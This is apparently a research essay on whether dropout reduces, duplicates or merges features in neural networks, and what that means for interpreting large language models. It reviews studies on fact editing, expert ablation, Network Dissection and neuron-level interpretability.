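A network can resist an adversarial change to its input by detecting properties of the input that are harder to alter, which adds new features and raises F. Dropout disturbs the layer and leaves the input intact, so copies of existing features are enough to resist it. These copies do not raise F, because units that always respond together form a single direction, which a sparse autoencoder can represent with one entry. In the linear model, too, extra width can at most restore the number of features to what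 it was without dropout.

This difference probably depends on the task. Transformers trained on modular addition with dropout used more frequencies than those trained with weight decay, and each additional frequency gave them another way to compute the same answer. When a task can be solved in several independent ways, a wide network might respond to dropout by adding features, much as it does in the abundance regime. However, the networks trained on parity tasks showed no sign of adding features, even though each of those tasks can also be solved in more than one way.

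## Larger networks and what dropout does to their interpretability

No one seems to have published a count of features in a large language model trained with and without dropout. The evidence that dropout lowers the count comes from toy models and from parity networks with a few thousand weights at most. Studies of larger networks have measured related properties, such as how easily a stored fact can be edited or how many units match a recognisable concept.

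### Dropout in current language models

Most developers of large language models have stopped dropping units during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the fall in the dropout rate from the original 0.5 to 0.1 in the early language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3 still used dropout, that PaLM used it only for later fine-tuning, and that developers of LLaMA-style models no longer document its use.

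A report that says a model was trained without dropout is stronger evidence than one that doesn't mention dropout. NVIDIA says this about its models in *Nemotron-H* (2025), *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

The usual explanation is that a model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so it gains little from dropout. Researchers still use dropout when models go through the same data repeatedly. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), models with 130 million parameters made ten passes over their data with a dropout rate of 0.1 in the attention layers. The 350-million-parameter models used no dropout and trained on much more data, with a single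 pass for English. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tests dropout as a way to help models handle texts longer than those they trained on.

Dropout could return to large models as developers run out of new text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe repeating training data as standard practice. They kept the total amount of training text fixed and varied how often it repeated. High dropout rates made models worse with little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from extreme repetition.

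### Performance with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They used dropout rates from 0 to 0.3, and applied dropout to some models only for the first 35% of training.

The models without dropout had the lowest loss. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage but only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even early dropout made the models worse. Liu and colleagues plot these differences but don't list them.

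*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports results for a much smaller model, an LSTM (an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time) with a hidden dimension of 64. Its best validation loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without, when the learning rate was tuned separately for each.

We would expect a higher loss if dropout removed features, but it could also mean that the models hadn't finished learning. Liu and colleagues found that the larger Pythia model learned more slowly with dropout, and that a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. The parity experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations either.

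The number of features a large model should lose is also hard to predict from theory. Its layers have thousands of units, and in the linear theory a wide layer loses little at a dropout rate of 0.1. But if Sarkar and Deka's estimate for Pythia-410M is right, one of that model's layers represents many times more features than it has units. That layer would be narrow for its task, with no spare units for copies of features, and the linear theory doesn't cover this case.

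### Editing facts and removing parts

If dropout spreads information over more units, stored facts should be harder to change. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT. They shuffled the answers within each type of fact, so a model might have to learn the wrong capital for a country. They trained each editing method on some phrasings of a fact and tested the result on others.

One method, MEND, changes the model's weights. With enough pretraining, its edits succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. The other method, ReFT, changes the activations in a few layers instead of the weights. It worked equally well in both kinds of model. Liu and colleagues call the models without dropout "slightly more editable".

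They hypothesize that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. A weight edit would then have to change every copy, while a change to the activations could override the fact after the model has combined the copies. But they did not look for these copies. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the ReFT result to ReFT making its edits in separate directions, so that the distance between stored facts matters less. BERT was also a better model without dropout, and that alone might have made it easier to edit.

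Jha and colleagues' results also suggest redundancy. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. They removed one expert at a time from trained models and measured how much the loss rose. In models that used 200 million parameters per token, dropout reduced the median rise at every level of repetition. Jha and colleagues suggest that dropout forces the model to represent features in several ways.

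That may be right, but the redundancy would probably have to be between layers. The dropout masks acted on each layer's combined output, so two experts in the same layer that contributed a feature to the same part of that output would lose it together, while a copy in another layer would have its own mask. It's also possible that each expert contributed less because the model had learned less, at least where dropout hurt performance.

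Elhoushi and colleagues found a similar effect with layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random during training. In models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, the average rate of skipping predicted how well a trained model worked with some of its layers removed. Unlike ordinary dropout, layer dropout also saves up to 25% of training computation at a similar or lower loss.

None of these experiments shows whether redundancy displaced other features. Liu and colleagues have released their pretrained models, so one could train sparse autoencoders on them without repeating the pretraining. Comparing the models' features would require the controls that the parity experiment lacked, such as checkpoints with equal loss and activations rescaled to the same size.

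### Units that match human concepts

An older study, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), counted the concepts that units detect in image networks with and without dropout. The study collected images in which people had marked the regions showing about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures and objects. For each unit in a network's last convolutional layer, it compared the regions where the unit's activation was in the top 0.5% with the marked regions. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

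"Network Dissection" compared AlexNet scene-recognition networks trained with and without dropout. The network without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard one, and its accuracy was 49.2% instead of 50.0%. The paper plots the detector counts but doesn't list them.

These numbers depend on whether concepts line up with single units, so they are not counts of features. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, 80% of the distinct detectors disappeared, although the rotated activations contained exactly the same information. In a later version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), new upper layers trained on rotated activations reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the original ones. The count misses any concept that is spread over several units or that nobody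 marked in the images.

Bau and colleagues examined a layer below the fully connected layers where dropout was applied, so dropout never deactivated the units they counted. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, fewer of that layer's units matched a visual concept. Dropout's effect seems to depend on where it is applied, but neither result shows whether the network represented more or fewer features.

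Width had a clearer effect. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. The wider layer had many more distinct detectors, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few detectors. Doimo and colleagues' experiments showed a similar limit, a critical width beyond which extra units mostly repeat existing features.

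### Units with one main job

Whether dropout could make a language model easier to interpret depends partly on how many jobs each unit does without it. Recent work suggests that units do fewer jobs than most researchers believed. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the units in the MLP layers of the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. The estimate treats a unit's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

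*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates units and what they contribute to a model's output. One unit in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about a password-cracking tool and to text about the Gospels. In both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. Units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

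Neither Cammarata nor Shone and Dunlap present dropout as a main part of their explanation. Their estimates describe finished language models, so they can't show how a different dropout rate would have changed those models.

Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. Llama 3.1 8B comes from a model family whose documentation no longer mentions dropout, so facts can probably spread over many units without it. The units involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still interpret how a fact is represented when it is spread out.

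Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reported that the smaller networks had broader units, such as one for cars in general, where larger networks had units for particular kinds of car. The smaller networks did not combine unrelated things. If dropout acts like a reduction in size, it might merge related features instead of deleting the least useful ones, though either would lower the feature count.

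*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in the experts of a Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This shows that the model depends on relatively few units at a time. Unlike results from removing random units, it is not evidence of redundancy, because the strongest activations always remain.

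*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models needed for each token if their loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many units. Someone inspecting the largest model would therefore have more units to follow, even though it used a smaller fraction of them.

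### Would fewer features make a network easier to inspect?

Fewer features would give an inspector less to check, and less superposition would mean less interference in each reading. In some toy models, strong dropout also aligned features with single units, so an inspector could read them without training a sparse autoencoder. But if units in current language models already rarely mix unrelated concepts, dropout has less to improve. Dropout would also make the model worse at its task when training data do not repeat.

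Redundancy makes a feature harder to remove, but not necessarily harder to read. If sixteen units carry equal copies of a feature, an inspector can read it from any of them, but switching one off removes only a sixteenth of the feature. Someone who tests the units one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them matters. Deleting the feature requires finding all sixteen. Reading also becomes harder if the units carry different mixtures of several features, as in the earlier four-unit example, because no single unit then gives the value of one feature alone.

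This could affect safety work that relies on single units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual units to detect harmful text, steer models and find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it. Extra copies of such knowledge would probably make it even harder to remove.

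Some of the features that dropout removes might also matter for safety. Training minimises an average loss, so a feature that is useful in one text out of a million lowers the loss very little, however serious that one case is. A feature that recognises a rare kind of dangerous request could therefore be among the first removed, and monitoring tools could then no longer use it. This is an inference from toy models and the linear theory, not a finding about language models.

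Features that dropout weakens but doesn't remove may be a bigger problem for inspection. A sparse autoencoder can miss them while later layers still use them, which would make the network look simpler than it is.
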